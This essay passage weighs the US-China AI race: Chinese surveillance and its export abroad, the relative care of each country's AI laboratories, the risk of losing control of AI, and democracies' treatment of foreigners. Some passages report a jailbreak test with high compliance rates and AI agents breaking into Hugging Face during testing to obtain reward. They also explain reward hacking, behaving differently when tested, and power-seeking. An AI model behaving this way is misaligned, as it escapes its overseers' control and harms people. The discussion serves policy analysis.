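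China has gone furthest with surveillance. Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* describes a national network that had 176 million cameras in 2017, with plans for 626 million by 2020, nearly one for every two citizens. The Party has also built a database of every adult's face. The paper cites research suggesting that this surveillance lets the Party repress dissidents and spend less on public goods. If so, it also harms people who have never thought of protesting, because they receive fewer public goods.

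Surveillance has not made protest impossible, though. In November 2022, people in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns in streets full of cameras, some holding up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of its restrictions within about two weeks. Police then used phone data to trace people who had been there, and held some of them for months. The surveillance probably made a second protest less likely. Carter and Carter add that the Party still uses informants and hired thugs, which suggests that machines have so far supplemented human enforcers without replacing them.

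Even with better policing of the public, dictators remain exposed to their own colleagues. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. This is perhaps only a little comfort, because software that monitors the public can also monitor generals, and a ruler with reliable machines would need fewer generals. The claim that AI could entrench a regime seems well supported, but the claim that it would do so permanently is a forecast about technology that nobody has yet used in this way.

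The main victims would be the rival's own citizens, whose interests count in full under an impartial standard. Nationally partial arguments ignore them or mention them only to show how wicked the rival is. The worked example assigned them a small loss from authoritarian dominance because it assumed they would live under the regime anyway, which may be wrong. Taiwan and South Korea were dictatorships until the late 1980s and became democracies within a few years. If China would otherwise have followed them within a generation or two, entrenching the regime would greatly harm its people, and their grandchildren even more.

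Racing might do little to help Chinese citizens, however. A secret police force does not need the best AI in the world. Security agencies in Xinjiang built their system with facial recognition that is now old. Chinese language models trail American ones by about half a year, so Beijing will probably have models good enough to read a nation's messages soon after Washington does. An American victory would free Chinese citizens only if the winner then forced the regime to change, or if Beijing lacked the chips to run such models on more than a billion people. Limits on chip sales might contribute to such a shortage, but a government can impose them without rushing its own laboratories. The impartial case for racing is therefore weaker here than the size of the harm suggests, unless the winner means to use its dominance inside China.

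### Surveillance technology sold abroad

If Chinese companies supply other governments with the tools of repression, the harm goes well beyond China. Several research teams have tried to measure the extent of this trade. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest record of it. The team started with a bibliography from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then searched the websites and press coverage of thousands of surveillance companies, with people checking each deal. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold to 136. The figures below, apart from the total number of deals, cover the 100 largest economies, of which the team classed 52 as autocracies or weak democracies and 48 as mature democracies.

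| Exports of surveillance AI, 2008–2021 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with all countries | 250 | 215 |
| Number of countries buying | 83 | 57 |
| Average deals per autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Average deals per mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Extra chance of selling to an autocracy or weak democracy, relative to other advanced technology | 22 percentage points | About zero |
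| More sales to autocracies and weak democracies in years of unrest | Yes | No |

China and the United States made similar numbers of sales, but to different customers. AI was the only advanced technology that China was more likely to sell to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. Beraja and colleagues attribute this to demand within China. Chinese police departments, partly to suppress unrest, hired facial recognition companies and gave them access to government data such as street video. The companies used the data to improve their products, and those that won such contracts became more likely to export. On this account, other governments are buying tools that Chinese companies developed for political control.

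When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation above its usual level, the country was roughly seven to ten percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. There was no similar rise in the years before the unrest. Among other Chinese technologies, only weapons purchases rose in the same way. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

Beraja and colleagues found that of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI than the median during periods of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy (4.7%). Of 23 that bought less, five did (21.7%). The gap suggests a large effect on entrenchment, but it rests on six countries and would have disappeared if two of the five had been in the other group. The quality of elections also declined alongside the imports, though the researchers do not claim that the imports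 caused this. They think a government that is tightening its grip may buy cameras and rig elections as parts of the same effort.

Carter and Carter come closer to identifying a cause. They studied 153 projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in which the Chinese company Huawei supplied digital technology to 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country, they used data from countries without such projects to estimate what would have happened without them. In autocracies, Huawei's technology led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and punishment of people for what they wrote online, but they found none of these effects in democracies. They did not find that expanding digital infrastructure in general increased repression, so they believe the effect is specific to Huawei. One of their examples is Venezuela, where another Chinese company, ZTE, helped the government create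 an identity card that records how people vote, their medical histories and their social media use. The government appears to have used the card to steer state resources towards its supporters.

Carter and Carter found that Huawei's projects followed market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid, not the type of government. This may not contradict Beraja and colleagues' finding about surveillance AI, because Carter and Carter's data covers cameras together with telephone and internet equipment, and every country needs telephones and internet. Both teams agree that the same equipment did measurable political damage only where institutions were already weak. Carter and Carter attribute the difference to laws on digital privacy, courts that punish violations and an active civil society. Chinese technology therefore seems not to turn free countries into police states,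 which broadly supports the scepticism of Yoo and Mueller, the scholars whom Ding quotes against Anthropic. This is only partly reassuring, because more than half of the 100 largest economies are autocracies or weak democracies, and the people living there are outsiders whose interests count under an impartial standard.

Western companies sell to such governments too. War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence, lists Israel, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia among the suppliers of products including spyware for tracking people's locations, hacking software and censorship filters. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises an investigation by two New York Times reporters into the American companies Intel and Nvidia, which supplied chips to Sugon, a Chinese company whose marketing made clear that it would use them for surveillance. Intel and Nvidia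 had presented the project as a success for their chips, but later withdrew that claim and said they had not known that the project might violate the rights of Uyghurs.

The table also doesn't show how many other sellers there are. The average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese sellers, 0.8 with American sellers and 5.5 with sellers from elsewhere. When autocracies and weak democracies bought American surveillance AI during unrest, their elections deteriorated by a similar amount, though the estimate is less certain. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a review of the research, notes that there is little direct evidence that Chinese products have more authoritarian potential than those of other suppliers. It also notes that researchers disagree about what to count, with some including any digital infrastructure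 and others only "smart city" systems.

A race to AGI would not stop this trade. The governments of rich democracies could do more to curb it by restricting their own companies and pressing other suppliers to do the same, as War on the Rocks recommends. Of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data, only three had announced bans on such sales, and those bans differed in scope.

However, a dominant authoritarian state might do something worse than sell cameras, by protecting friendly dictators from their own people. Carter and Carter recall that many autocrats during the Cold War received money in return for joining the Western or the Eastern bloc. When the Berlin Wall fell they lost this leverage, and many had to permit reforms. If an authoritarian power had a decisive strategic advantage, its clients would never lose their patron. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric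 Authoritarianism* already warns that Beijing could export its style of government through technologies such as "city brains", which pool data from across a city. The US Congress provides most of the Endowment's funding, so a sceptical outsider will want to check its warnings. The Cold War precedent doesn't rely on the Endowment's claims, but it involves both blocs, so an outsider would also have to ask which dictators a dominant America would protect.

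### Noticing and correcting mistakes

An Australian supporter of an American lead in AI has publicly asked whether his preference is merely selfish, since he has more friends in the United States than in China, has spent more time there, and finds its culture closer to his own. He says he would still support the American side, but not for all of the usual reasons. He thinks, for example, that a regime with nothing left to fear might police opinions less, although he concedes that dictators have rarely relaxed once secure. He worries more about whether moral views could still change in a world under the CCP.

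He observes that over the past few centuries people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously. If moral progress continues, some ideas that seem absurd now will turn out to be right. A society with open argument and many centres of power is more likely to produce such ideas and act on them than one in which a few officials decide what counts as true. He attributes China's relative lack of openness to its system of government rather than its culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more open.

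Some of this would fail Hare's exchange of roles. The Australian believes that most moral progress began in the West, and he counts it against China that the ethical schools he admires are more prominent in the West. Someone who learned her values in Chengdu could find as many advanced ideas in Chinese history. In the fifth century BC, the philosopher Mozi taught that people should care for strangers' families and states as they do for their own, which is close to the impartial standard. A critic reminded the Australian that belief in eternal punishment for unbelievers is also more prominent in the West, and both countries keep animals in factory farms.

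The case for openness does not depend on any of this. It appeals to people who suspect that their values are mistaken and want to live where others can tell them so. A Confucian, a Catholic and a utilitarian could each accept it.

The best-known evidence comes from famines. During China's Great Leap Forward, from 1958 to 1961, local officials exaggerated harvests because reporting the truth was dangerous, the state went on collecting grain, and tens of millions of people died. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist, argued that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because journalists report hunger and governments that ignore it lose elections. Sen's own work also shows the argument's limits. In 1989, he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused more extra deaths every eight years than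 the entire Chinese famine. Indian newspapers and voters had reacted strongly to the prospect of starvation, but much less to the everyday deaths of poor children.

China has also corrected some of its worst policies. After Mao died in 1976, his successors broke up the communes he had created, and hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty. But that correction had to wait for his death, and a regime entrenched by AI might not get even that opportunity to change course. The one-child policy lasted from 1980 to 2015, although many Chinese demographers had called for its end years earlier.

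Democracies have also been slow to correct their wrongs, particularly against people without a vote. Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861. The United States abolished slavery four years later, and it took a civil war to do so. Americans were far freer than Russians to argue about the question, but enslaved people could not vote. Openness therefore seems to help a society discover its errors more reliably than it leads the society to correct them. If the leading country's AI harmed people abroad, they could complain but would have no vote either.

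Competition between states also corrects mistakes, because people can compare what different governments do. Mainland Chinese can see how Taiwan turned out, and Americans can see how other rich countries provide health care. Even a democracy with a decisive strategic advantage could end much of this, by accident or on purpose. So the argument from error correction is a good reason to fear permanent CCP dominance, but it is also a reason to prefer a world with several powerful open societies to one under a single government, a conclusion most supporters of the race would not welcome. The argument supports the regime-type argument only if the alternative to American dominance is Chinese dominance.

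### Whose laboratories are more careful?

Anthropic cites several figures as evidence that Chinese laboratories take less care. By 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published evaluations of whether their models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model from 2025, with a common "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. In April 2026, an independent assessment found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was also far less likely than the leading American models to refuse requests about CBRN weapons. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers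 that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has the weights can remove any safeguards.

These figures matter everywhere because a terrorist who got help with a virus from a poorly protected model could start an epidemic in any country. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and the testers work for the American government, so both have an interest in the result. But other laboratories can repeat a test of refusals, and the gap is too large for small differences in method to explain.

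The figures are weaker evidence about the danger of losing control. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may still deceive its developers or break out of a test environment, and a laboratory can be careful without publishing anything. The 94% figure also describes only one model, which is now more than a year old. Even if the United States won the race, Chinese developers might still publish weights unless the winner stopped them.

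In 2026 some people who fear runaway AI made the opposite comparison, arguing that the Chinese party-state is more willing than the United States to slow AI development. The CCP wants above all to stay in power, so an AI system that nobody controls is a threat to it, much as a foreign army would be. On this view, the drive for power that critics dislike in the Party is a reason to trust it to keep AI under control. The Party already places officials inside companies to watch for other threats. It has also put other goals ahead of speed. Beijing has resisted importing Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington allowed their sale, and Chinese authorities have publicised court rulings that protect workers whom companies tried to replace with AI. American companies, by contrast, have resisted regulation and celebrated replacing workers.

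The evidence on chips is weak because Beijing's stated desire for a domestic chip industry is enough to explain its reluctance. The court rulings may slow AI adoption, but they do not require anyone to test AI. A more serious objection is that officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news from their superiors. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory who noticed that a model was deceiving its testers would have to report this to the right official, and that official would have to be willing to hear it. An American engineer could also go to a journalist, though at some risk to her career.

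If the argument is right, the Party's determination to keep power would make it cautious about runaway AI. The same determination makes it likely to use AI to entrench its rule. That determination will reassure people who expect AI to escape human control unless someone intervenes, and frighten people who expect AI to do what its owners want. Much of the disagreement about which country should lead comes from different expectations about whether AI will stay under its owners' control, not from different opinions of China.

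Events in the United States have since made American caution look less reliable. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation* of the attack in August. Rendall and colleagues cite this report and OpenAI's own as evidence that, to get a reward, AI systems now knowingly break the rules that should constrain them.

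The attack is not strong evidence that American laboratories are less careful than Chinese ones. The American laboratories build the most capable systems, so they would probably have the first serious failures even if they took more precautions. A weaker model that behaved as badly might not have got into Hugging Face. American failures are also much easier to learn about, which is the advantage that the argument from error correction predicts. OpenAI and METR published what they found, and a similar incident at a Chinese laboratory might never have become public.

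American companies' response to the information has been more mixed. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models, which shows that a leading laboratory can slow down. But Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic, one of the more cautious companies, had dropped its pledge to stop development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This suggests that competition has already weakened one of the commitments that are supposed to make American leadership safer.

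### If control of AI is lost

The type of government matters much less if the first superintelligence does not obey any government. Rendall and colleagues explain why this could happen. Developers train AI systems by rewarding a stand-in for the behaviour they want, and a capable system may learn to collect the reward in ways they did not intend. Good behaviour in a test does not reveal a system's goals, since many different goals would produce it, and some of the latest systems can tell when they are being tested and act differently. Whatever its goals, a system would be more likely to achieve them if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. It could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity's position with that of ants in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric dam.

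A system like this would obey neither Congress nor the Party, even if it came from a laboratory that answered to one of them. Americans, Chinese and Peruvians would all lose, which is why the formula gave the catastrophe the same value for everyone. Its likelihood is disputed. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher, though not all such systems would be superintelligent. Rendall and colleagues accept that none of their scenarios is certain.

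Safety can still be a reason to favour one side if its laboratories are less likely to lose control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first superintelligence would escape control 10% of the time if an American laboratory built it and 15% of the time if a Chinese one did, and that racing would raise the chance of an American laboratory being first from 60% to 80%.

| | Chance that an American laboratory is first | Risk if American | Risk if Chinese | Overall risk |
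|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without racing | 60% | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| Racing, with no loss of care | 80% | 10% | 15% | 11% |
| Racing, with two points of added risk on each side | 80% | 12% | 17% | 13% |

If nobody becomes less careful, racing lowers the overall risk by one point, which is the rise in the chance of an American victory (20 points) multiplied by the safety gap (5 points). As a safety measure, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to the risk on both sides. If Chinese laboratories would fail 30% of the time, the gap would be 20 points and racing could be worth up to four points of added risk. If the gap were zero, racing would not lower the risk at all. Supporters of the race therefore have to show that American laboratories are safer by a wide margin and would remain so while racing.

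The second condition is hard to meet. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time for alignment work, diverts money and staff from it, and makes it harder for Americans and Chinese to cooperate. Anthropic accepts part of this, but its remedy is a larger lead. Rendall and colleagues also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that governments would tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind, an attitude they compare with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A person may take that view about her own life, but a government that acted on it would also be choosing for people in other countries.

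Winning the race would not remove the danger that other laboratories pose either. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Unless the winner was strong enough to stop all of them, the least cautious could still cause the catastrophe.

So the measures that most reduce the danger of losing control often do not depend on who leads. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if governments fail to agree on limits, because whoever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it. That would lower both the American and Chinese figures in the table, without either government having to trust the other to lose the race.

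## How do democracies treat people who cannot vote in them?

If AI systems obey their owners, what an outsider gains or loses depends on the government that controls the best ones. Supporters of the regime-type argument expect an elected government to use that power better than an unelected one. But an elected government answers to its own voters, and only about 155 million people, roughly one in fifty worldwide, voted in the 2024 American presidential election. For a Peruvian or a Nigerian, the closest thing to direct evidence on premise 4 is how democracies have treated outsiders, compared with how China has.

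### Democratic control and control by a democracy

"Democratic control of AI" can mean that the people AI affects have a say over it, or that a government elected by some of them controls it. If that government is the American one, the two meanings are much the same for Americans, but Kenyans could have no say at all under the second.

Political theorists discuss this gap using the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the sky to cool the planet, giving some countries milder weather and others worse storms. If most Americans expected to benefit and supported the project, it would have the backing of a democracy, but people in the stormier countries would have had no influence over it.

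The philosopher Robert Goodin takes the principle furthest. He argues that we cannot know whom a decision will affect until we know what the decision is, which depends on who takes part in making it. He would therefore give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision where at least one of the options might affect them. Few decisions fit this description as well as whether to build a technology that could give one state dominance over all the others.

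Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he noted that it had awkward results. Every issue would need a different electorate, and people with more at stake might deserve more votes. As a reason for caution, he also cited a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the outcome mattered so much to them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* adds that the principle can exclude people, since anyone a decision doesn't affect would lose their say in it.

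Milder versions of the principle avoid most of these problems. Fung and Gray describe some that give outsiders a right to speak, or that require officials to review how their decisions will affect people abroad. The principle can also serve as a warning that something may be wrong when a decision harms people who have no means of objecting. That warning applies to an American race to superintelligence as well as a Chinese one.

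Some theorists prefer a narrower principle, that a government owes a vote only to people subject to its laws. At present this would leave out nearly all foreigners. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could enforce terms like those in Leopold Aschenbrenner's offer. Kenyans would then be subject to rules made in Washington, and even the narrower principle would give them some claim to a say. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) concludes that this principle has serious difficulties of its own and works best as one part of the all-affected principle.

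### Mill on India and Thucydides on Athens

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a government is free when it answers to the people it rules and a despotism when it answers to some other people, even if those people are free themselves. He had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf. He thought the British public knew too little about India to notice when officials governed it badly, or to praise them when they governed it well.

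Mill also explained why the British public, when it did take an interest in India, tended to interfere in the wrong place. British settlers there had friends and newspapers at home, so Parliament heard their complaints but seldom those of Indian peasants. Technology companies have a similar advantage today. In June 2025, Canada was about to collect a tax on large digital firms, most of them American. Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada dropped the tax within days. Canada is a rich ally with an elected government, so a poorer country could expect less consideration.

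Mill did not support Indian self-government. He believed that despotism suited peoples he considered backward, and his solution was a permanent body of expert administrators much like his former employer. But his argument about knowledge and incentives does not depend on those beliefs. He also saw one benefit in the system, which was that officials had to defend themselves in public, so at least a few well-informed people would judge what they had done.

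The Bengal famine of 1943 shows how far such publicity can fall short. Amartya Sen estimated that about three million people died in it. Britain had a parliament and a fairly free press, and a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta published photographs of the starving. The British government still refused most of the shipping that its officials in India asked for. The war partly explains the famine, since Japan had occupied Burma, which supplied Bengal with rice. Yet India has had no famine on that scale since 1947, when its government became accountable to Indians.

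Ancient Athens was a far more direct democracy than modern ones, and its citizens voted on the lives of the people in their empire. In 427 BC they put down a revolt in Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos. The historian Thucydides relates that the assembly, in anger, voted to kill every man in the city and enslave the women and children. Many citizens regretted it by the next day, and the assembly met again. Cleon, who had proposed the massacre, reminded them that "your empire is a despotism" and warned against pity. His opponent Diodotus appealed to Athens' interests rather than to pity. He said that "the question is not justice, but how to make the Mytileneans useful to Athens", and argued that a massacre would make other rebels fight to the end. He won narrowly. A ship carrying the new decision reached Mytilene just in time to stop the massacre, though the Athenians still executed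 more than a thousand men.

An open debate saved most of Mytilene, which an autocrat's officials might not have been able to do. But the debate was about Athenian interests, and the Mytileneans could only lobby. Eleven years later Athens attacked the small island of Melos for refusing to join its alliance. When the Melians surrendered, the Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and sent five hundred settlers to take over the land. No modern-style court or constitution limited the assembly, so the comparison with Washington is loose, but it does suggest that voters' own freedom gives them little reason to respect other people's.

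### What the democratic peace covers

Supporters of democratic leadership can point to one of the strongest regularities in the study of war, which is that democracies rarely fight each other. In 1964 the American researcher Dean Babst examined 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025) reviews later studies, which compare pairs of states year by year. Most of them support his finding.

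Peace between two democracies might still have some other cause, such as wealth or trade. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain the pattern away. That makes the finding five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. Christopher Layne, however, studied crises in which democracies nearly fought, including those between Britain and the United States in 1861 and 1895, and concluded that power and self-interest had kept the peace. *Triangulating War* (2018) reports 19,856 versions of one statistical model, each leaving out a different pair of countries. Only two of the ten most influential pairs were consistently democratic. The finding may therefore owe more to how often the other pairs fight,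 as the United States and North Korea did, than to any special peace among democracies.

Whatever its cause, the democratic peace is a pattern between pairs of democracies. It offers some reassurance to people in Peru, which elects its government, but much less to people in Egypt or Vietnam. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden calculated in 2025 that 72% of the world's people live in autocracies, a figure that depends partly on its disputed classification of India as an autocracy.

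The evidence is mixed on the claim that democracies are more peaceful in general, which would reassure everyone if it were true. Quackenbush and Rudy (2009), in *Evaluating the Monadic Democratic Peace*, tried four measures of democracy and found "little, if any" support for the claim. Boehmer (2008), in *A Reassessment of Democratic Pacifism at the Monadic Level of Analysis*, found that democracies were less likely to start militarized conflicts between 1884 and 1999. An older study by Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali, covering 1816 to 1976, found that democracies did start conflicts with non-democracies but were less likely to escalate them into war. Democracies may be somewhat less warlike than other states, but the difference is small enough to disappear when researchers change their methods.

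The political scientist John Owen's explanation of the democratic peace makes it even less reassuring. He argues that citizens of liberal countries trust foreign states that they *perceive* as liberal and suspect the rest. Outsiders would then be safe only while voters in the dominant country saw the outsiders' government as liberal, and the outsiders would have no vote on that either.

### Covert action and war

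Democracies have also attacked one another's governments in secret. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke used declassified records to list every attempt by the United States to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. She counted 64 covert attempts and 6 open ones. About four in ten of the covert attempts succeeded. The United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the covert attempts, and at least six of the covert attempts aimed to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian regime.

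In 1954 the CIA organised the overthrow of Jacobo Árbenz, whom Guatemalans had elected four years earlier. Military governments ruled for most of the next three decades, and a civil war lasted from 1960 to 1996. A UN-backed truth commission estimated that more than 200,000 people died or disappeared in the war, and held the state and its allied militias responsible for 93% of the abuses it documented. O'Rourke found that countries where the United States had toppled the government tended to become less democratic and more prone to civil war and mass killing. Some of them were unstable already, so the coups may not explain the whole difference.

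Several theories of the democratic peace rely on public debate, in which leaders have to justify a war to voters and opponents. Leaders who act in secret avoid that debate. This is a bad precedent for advanced AI, because a government could use AI for hacking, propaganda or sabotage that its own citizens never heard about.

Democracies don't reliably protect outsiders in open war either. Alexander Downes found that in wars between states from 1816 to 2003, democracies were no less likely than other states to target civilians, and were more likely to do so in long wars of attrition. He thinks elections are part of the cause, because voters punish leaders for the deaths of their country's soldiers, so leaders under pressure look for ways of winning that shift the deaths to foreigners. Britain tried to starve Germany with a naval blockade in the First World War, and American bombers killed around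 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945.

Most such studies leave out colonial wars. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023) covers 193 colonial wars from 1816 to 2003 and finds that three quarters of the states involved targeted civilians, compared with less than a third in wars between states. Colonial powers were more likely to do so when they saw their opponents as belonging to a different race, and when they relied on settlers, the group that Mill had warned about. Not all of these powers were democracies, but they included Britain, France and the United States. *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace* (Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen 2003) accepts that democracies have repeatedly fought colonial wars but denies that this refutes the democratic peace.

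In *Letting go without a fight*, however, Goldsmith and He (2008) found that between 1900 and 1994 democratic empires were significantly less likely than undemocratic ones to go to war with colonies seeking independence. Portugal's dictatorship fought in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau until its own officers overthrew it in 1974. But France, a democracy, fought for nearly eight years in Algeria, so the tendency has large exceptions. Goldsmith and He attribute the difference mainly to limits on what presidents and ministers can do alone, and much less to popular pressure. This suggests that a dominant democracy's treatment of outsiders would depend largely on how well its legislature and courts still restrain the executive.

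Democracies have probably become more careful in war too. Human Rights Watch estimated that NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 killed about 500 civilians. Many of the wars in Downes's data were fought before armies had precise weapons, when voters saw little of what happened abroad. A public that is shocked by dead civilians gives its government a reason to avoid killing them, or at least to avoid being seen killing them.

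### Vaccines and foreign aid

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how rich democracies shared an urgently needed new technology, which is some evidence of whether a democratic AI leader would share its benefits. By mid-November 2020, before Western regulators had approved any COVID-19 vaccine, governments had reserved 7.48 billion doses. In the *British Medical Journal*, Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated that 51% of these were for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's population. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while many rich countries were already offering a third. Using a model, researchers at the University of Warwick later estimated that sharing doses according to need would have prevented more than a million deaths by the end of 2021.

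People in countries without Covid vaccine factories had to wait for doses, whether the producers were democracies or not. In the first half of 2021, China exported far more doses than the United States, mostly by selling them. It could spare them partly because strict lockdowns had kept infections low at home. Its vaccines also gave weaker protection than the best Western ones. The European Union exported a large share of the doses it made. The United States went on to donate more doses than any other country, but only after it had enough for everyone at home who wanted one. India, a democracy and the main supplier to poorer countries, stopped most of its exports when its own cases soared in spring 2021.

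Foreign aid gives better evidence that democracies can be generous. In 2003 George W. Bush started a programme to treat and prevent HIV, mainly in Africa, for patients who could not vote for him. The American government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. A 2025 study in the *Lancet* estimated that the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) had prevented about 91 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. China has never run a health programme abroad on that scale.

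Donald Trump froze most foreign aid on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and by March his administration had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes. One study forecast that the cuts would cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The estimated total ranges from about 8.5 million to nearly 20 million. The researchers compared death rates in 133 countries that had received different amounts of American money, then assumed that withdrawing aid would raise death rates just as giving it had lowered them. Other donors may fill some gaps, and Washington kept some of its most effective programmes, so the true figure could be lower. Even a tenth of the forecast would exceed the death toll of most recent wars.

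An impartial judge should not conclude that the United States treats foreigners worse than a country that never gave much, because a government that saved tens of millions of people and then stopped has still done more for them. But the patients depended on decisions made by people who had little reason to think about them. Surveys by the health research organisation KFF have found that Americans on average believe foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget, when it takes about 1%. Mill's complaint that a distant public cannot judge what is done in its name fits this rather well. Any election could similarly reverse a promise by the leading country to share the benefits of superintelligence, and the people relying on that promise could do nothing to stop it.

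### What restrains democracies abroad

Outsiders have some protection in a democracy that they would lack in an autocracy, mostly because voters speak up for them. In 1969 the journalist Seymour Hersh revealed that American soldiers had murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai the year before. His reporting strengthened opposition to the war, and the army prosecuted some of those responsible but convicted only one. MacDonald mentions a French colonial official who complained that the public at home got upset too quickly about reports of brutality. Officials hid the truth with euphemisms, which they would not have needed if they had not feared the public's reaction. Nothing similar has happened over China's 1979 war with Vietnam, which Chinese journalists still cannot examine freely.

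Courts sometimes help foreigners directly. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention before American judges. In 2013, after elderly Kenyans had won two preliminary rulings in London, the British government agreed to pay £19.9 million to 5,228 people over torture during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. By then the claimants had waited half a century, and many victims had died. But in 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no free-speech rights under the US Constitution.

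Allies of the United States have been able to leave, which for a small country may be the most important difference from an alliance with the Soviet Union. American troops left France after it withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966 and told them to go. In 1991 the Philippine Senate voted twelve to eleven to end the lease on Subic Bay, a huge American naval base, and the Americans left the following year. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, Soviet tanks entered Budapest within days.

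The same record has exceptions. Guatemalans and Chileans were not free to choose a government that Washington distrusted, and Trump has threatened to take Greenland, which belongs to a NATO ally. France and the Philippines could also have sought support elsewhere, and the United States had a rival that would have used any attempt to hold them by force as propaganda. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no such rival, so past freedom to leave is weaker evidence of how the United States would act after winning such an advantage than of how it leads today.

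### Is "authoritarian" the right worry?

Nathan Robinson, the editor of the American magazine *Current Affairs*, argues that we should judge which country can safely hold powerful new weapons by how aggressive it is toward other countries, rather than by whether it is authoritarian. In *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, he points out that a government can be authoritarian toward its own people without threatening anyone else. He considers the United States much more aggressive and dangerous than China, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats against Greenland, and says that China has done nothing comparable.

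Robinson's distinction is a good one, and many versions of the regime-type argument overlook it. Moving from "China represses its citizens" to "China would oppress Peruvians" requires evidence about China's conduct abroad. The evidence from the 21st century supports Robinson. Iraq Body Count has documented more than 185,000 violent civilian deaths in Iraq since the American invasion of 2003, caused by insurgents and militias as well as foreign troops. China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979.

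Robinson's claim that China has nothing comparable looks wrong over a longer period. In 1950 Chinese troops entered Tibet, which had run its own affairs for nearly four decades, and in 1959 they crushed an uprising there. In February 1979 China invaded Vietnam to punish it for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, a Cambodian regime allied with Beijing and responsible for well over a million deaths. The fighting lasted about a month and killed tens of thousands of people. The United States also acted badly in that episode, voting to let the ousted regime keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations.

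| Conduct towards outsiders | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Major military action abroad since 1980 | Panama, Iraq (twice), Afghanistan, Libya and Iran, among others | Clashes with Vietnam and India, but no full-scale war |
| Attempts to replace foreign governments | 70 between 1947 and 1989, by O'Rourke's count | Aid to communist rebels in South-East Asia during the Cold War, with no comparable count |
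| An international ruling it rejected | Nicaragua, 1986, on American support for rebels and the mining of harbours | South China Sea, 2016, on its claim to most of the sea |
| Land governed by others that it claims or has threatened to take | Greenland | Taiwan, and areas along the Indian border |
| Restraint when it was stronger | Left its bases in the Philippines in 1992 | Accepted less than half the disputed land in many border settlements |

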